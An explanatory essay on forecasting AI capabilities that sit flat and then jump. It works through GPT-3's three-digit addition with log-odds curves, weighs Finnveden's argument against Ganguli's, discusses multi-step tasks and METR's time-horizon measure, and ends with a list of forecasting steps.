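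The result also depends on how the forecaster weights the tasks. Finnveden's 11 categories contained roughly 50 benchmarks, ten of them arithmetic. Arithmetic makes up about 20% of the average if every benchmark counts equally, but 9% if every category does. A 50-point rise in arithmetic therefore lifts the average by about 10 points under the first weighting and 4.5 points under the second.

Weighting by category is the better default, because ten arithmetic tests measure closely related skills. But the weights then depend on how the categories are chosen. Merging arithmetic and scrambling into one category of symbol puzzles would cut their joint weight from 18% to 10%. Ideally, the weights should reflect the purpose of the forecast, for example by matching the share of working time that people spend on each kind of task. Calculating the average with and without the outliers shows how much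 their weight matters.

### Three-digit addition before and after the bend

To fit an S-curve to a single task, a forecaster can convert each score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), draw a straight line and convert it back to percentages. For GPT-3's three-digit addition, the figures are:

| Model size | Score | Log-odds | Gain per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.15% | −6.50 | |
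| 6.7B | 0.90% | −4.70 | 0.31 |
| 13B | 8.4% | −2.39 | 2.42 |
| 175B | 80.4% | 1.41 | 1.01 |

Suppose a forecaster draws a line through the log-odds of the scores at 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters. The line rises by 0.31 per doubling of parameters. The full GPT-3 is 4.7 doublings larger than the 6.7-billion model, so its log-odds should be 4.7 × 0.31 = 1.47 higher, at −3.23, which is a score of about 4%. A line through the 6.7-billion and 13-billion models instead gives log-odds of 6.68, or a score of over 99%. The actual score was 80.4%.

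The smallest model solved three problems out of 2,000. The forecast would have been 9% if it had solved one and 2% if it had solved six, so luck doesn't explain the forecast of 4%.

The forecast of over 99% is much closer in percentage points but slightly further off in log-odds. It implies about one wrong answer in 800, while GPT-3 got one in five wrong. It would have been useful for predicting whether the model could add three-digit numbers at all, but it would have greatly overstated how reliable the answers were.

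Scores from before the bend contain almost no information about where the bend will come or how steep the line will be after it. Once the rise has begun, the scores still don't show how long the steepest part will last. The log-odds rose by 2.42 per doubling between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, then by an average of only 1.01 per doubling. The forecast also depends on the formula. The power-law formula in the earlier back-test gave a forecast of 82% from the same two models, and two scores can't show which formula is right. A forecaster at this point should give a wide range that includes slopes much gentler than the latest one.

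S-curves give better forecasts when there are more models near the bend. Ruan and colleagues could often forecast where scores would take off using only models slightly above chance, but they had many models from different developers. For GPT-3's three-digit addition, the only warning was the score of one model with about a thirteenth of the full model's parameters.

### Finer measures and probabilities

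When every model still scores near zero on a task, a finer measure may show progress. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist (2021) gave GPT-2 models a list of US presidents and checked how highly they ranked the start of each new name. The smaller models were not good at ranking the right name first, but they often ranked it in their top ten. A forecaster could track that rank as models grow.

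Converting the finer measure back into the score that matters is difficult. A rise in the right answer's rank doesn't show when that answer will come first. Performance on some tasks also jumps on continuous measures, as Snell and colleagues found with the probability of the right answer on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Forecasters can trust the conversion more if they can check it on an easier version of the task that some models already pass.

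The remaining option is to give probabilities for when the jump will come. Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster who had seen the addition scores up to 6.7 billion parameters gave an 80% chance that three-digit addition would pass 50% within the next thousandfold increase in model size, and thought the jump was equally likely to come in each doubling. The chance of passing 50% by 175 billion parameters is then 38%. If the score would be about 90% after a jump and 2% without one, the average forecast is 35%. But a score near 35% is one of the least likely outcomes, so the average would mislead anyone who planned around it.

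In the same example, a flat line is only weak evidence against a later jump. If the 13-billion-parameter model had still scored 1%, the chance of a jump by the time models reached 175 billion parameters would have fallen only from 38% to 33%.

Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning method estimates such probabilities from data. Their distributions generally peaked near the point where scores actually began to rise, with a tail towards later dates. They also applied the method to APPS, a set of hard programming problems of which no Llama 2 model solved more than 0.16%. They forecast that scores would begin to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. Checking this would require a larger model trained on the same data.

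The method could forecast about four times ahead in compute, but only about twice ahead on two of the four benchmarks. Snell and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's forecasts, which spanned a thousandfold increase in compute but covered abilities that had already begun to improve.

### Are sudden gains confined to narrow tasks?

Finnveden argued that sudden gains occur on narrow tasks that have a trick to learn, so usefulness across a wide range of tasks should grow steadily. Ganguli and colleagues used the same addition scores to argue that if accuracy on three-digit addition can go from under 1% to 80%, harmful abilities that small models lack may also appear abruptly in large ones, and developers may find them difficult to anticipate.

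They gave two other examples. DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30% on MMLU at sizes below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. In a family of Google models that write programs, doubling model size raised the share of attempts that solved a given problem from 6% to 13%. The MMLU result counts against Finnveden's argument because the test covers many subjects and can't be solved with a single trick. But the second-largest Gopher model had only about 7 billion parameters, so the scores may have risen gradually across that fortyfold gap in size.

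Ganguli and colleagues' evidence about harm shows gradual change rather than jumps. The toxicity of their models' text rose smoothly with size. They also had models predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a use the researchers oppose. Accuracy rose with size to 63%, close to the 66% of COMPAS, an existing risk-scoring algorithm. False predictions of reoffending also became increasingly more likely for Black defendants than for white defendants. This experiment supports a different concern, that a harmful ability can grow gradually and still surprise people because nobody thought to test for it.

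Finnveden and Ganguli can both be right because general usefulness depends on many abilities, while a single dangerous ability can cause harm. Suppose there are 50 dangerous abilities, and each has an independent 5% chance of appearing in the next generation of models. On average, two or three will appear, so the total grows slowly. But the chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. Dangerous abilities may therefore appear suddenly even if general usefulness grows steadily.

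nostalgebraist questioned what the scores measure in the first place, since larger models also get better at guessing from the prompt which task the writer means. A rising few-shot score can therefore exaggerate the gain in skill, and a low one can underestimate what a small model could do. On most tasks in the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had extra training on each task. nostalgebraist thought that training a model on the task was a much better way to find out what it could do.

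nostalgebraist also expected jumps to be rare, on the grounds that training pushes a growing model to become passable at everything before it excels at anything. GPT-3's arithmetic was the only exception the post named. In November 2021, nostalgebraist added two sudden jumps from BIG-Bench's early results and withdrew support for some of the post's claims. The prediction that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not has turned out to be wrong, since models can now complete software projects that take professionals many hours. The criticism of few-shot scores is still sound. A flat line may mean that models lack a skill or only that the prompt fails to bring it out.

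### One missing skill or many steps

Real tasks can resemble arithmetic in two ways. Some depend on one narrow skill, such as reading an unusual notation, and a model that lacks that skill fails nearly every time. Others consist of many steps that must all succeed.

A varied job can belong to the second kind. Suppose a job has 50 independent steps and any mistake ruins the result. A model that gets 90% of steps right finishes the job 0.5% of the time. At 99% it finishes 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 95% of the time. The success rate would look like a jump on a chart even if the job required dozens of different skills. This is the main weakness in Finnveden's argument, because breadth makes progress gradual only if partial success has value.

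Forecasters can also get more warning for a task with many steps than for one that depends on a single missing skill, because they can measure success on each step long before any model finishes the whole task. When a single skill is missing, there may be little to measure until a model begins to acquire it.

Finnveden's examples of useful work included customer service, making bookings and finding citations. These consist of many short, separate requests, so a system that handles 40% of them is already useful, and each improvement makes it slightly more so. His argument fits this kind of work well, but long projects less well, especially if nobody checks the work along the way.

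The 50-step calculation probably overstates how suddenly models start to succeed, because a model can notice and correct its mistakes. But learning to correct mistakes could itself cause a sudden improvement, since it would help with many long tasks at once.

### Measuring task length instead

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a measure that suits long projects better than a score on a fixed task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in time a human expert needs, that the model completes half the time. The tasks mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have to be coherent pieces of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task. For each model, METR fits a curve of the form

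log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(t)

where t is the human time and α and β are constants for that model. The log-odds are zero at the time horizon, which is therefore 2^(α/β).

Since the tasks range from very short to very long, a model can usually do some but not others. The horizon can therefore grow steadily while success on individual tasks jumps.

Applying the same idea to GPT-3's addition scores shows how much it helps. With the number of digits in place of log₂(t), the curve gives the length of sum that each model gets right half the time:

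| Model size | 125M | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in each number | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.6 |

These figures use the two- and three-digit scores for the smaller models and the three- and four-digit scores for the full GPT-3. The values below 2 are extrapolations, because the addition tests started at two digits. The jump is now a milder bend but still hard to forecast. A line through the 125-million- and 6.7-billion-parameter models predicts 1.9 digits for the full GPT-3, and a line through the 6.7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models predicts 5.3.

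METR's time horizon has followed a steadier trend. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), it doubled every four months in METR's original plot, and some abilities are still improving exponentially in the November 2026 update. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks for that update. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

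The measure assumes that difficulty rises steadily with human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced log₂(t) with a flexible curve fitted to 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks taking 30. In that range, a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Difficulty may not rise steadily on longer tasks either. If it levels off again, the horizon could grow suddenly, and if it rises more steeply, the horizon could stall.

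The data are also thinnest for long tasks. METR's January 2026 update increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. A few tasks can have a large effect on the result. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but had a horizon of only 59 minutes. It had failed all six samples in the two-to-four-hour range.

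Analysis choices matter more as models approach the limit of the task set. A METR note from March 2026 reports that fixing one modelling mistake lowered recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models. The shape of the trend is also uncertain. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) found that four growth curves fit about equally well but gave different forecasts. Steady exponential growth gave a 95% range of June 2031 to October 2033 for reaching a horizon of 125 years of human work, while one accelerating curve gave July 2028 to March 2032.

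Even a perfect trend would not show which tasks models will learn next. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length, and the next model may go from always failing a particular task to always succeeding at it.

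The time horizon is also a poor guide to work that is hard to score. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. This task matters for AI research, and the rising time horizon doesn't show when models will start to produce useful evaluations. Task-length measures are good for forecasting general progress on checkable work, but a forecaster interested in one ability still has to account for flat performance on that ability.

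### Choosing a treatment

These steps match the treatment to the likely cause of the flat line:

1. Decide whether the question is about general performance or one ability. For general performance, keep all the relevant tasks, group similar tests into categories, and calculate the average with and without the outliers.
2. For one ability, count the models that score clearly above chance. If there are several, fit S-curves of more than one shape to them and give a range. If there are only one or two, as with three-digit addition in 2020, treat the slope as unknown.
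3. If scores are still at the floor, try clearer prompts, different tokens and some training on the task. If any of these brings success, the obstacle may be the format, and developers could remove it without a larger model. If the training helps, repeat it with different numbers of examples to estimate when few-shot scores will rise, but only two to four times ahead in compute.
4. If the task has many steps, measure success on each one and forecast that. Then use shorter versions of the task to check how well success on the steps predicts success on the whole.
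5. If the test contains only items that fooled another model, as ANLI's test sets mostly do, don't treat a chance-level score as proof that the skill is missing. Forecast the skill from an ordinary test, and forecast the adversarial score separately.
6. If none of this gives a signal, estimate how often similar tasks have jumped and spread the probability over a wide range of model sizes. For a harmful ability, prepare for the early end of that range and test every new model, since the whole jump may happen between one model and the next.
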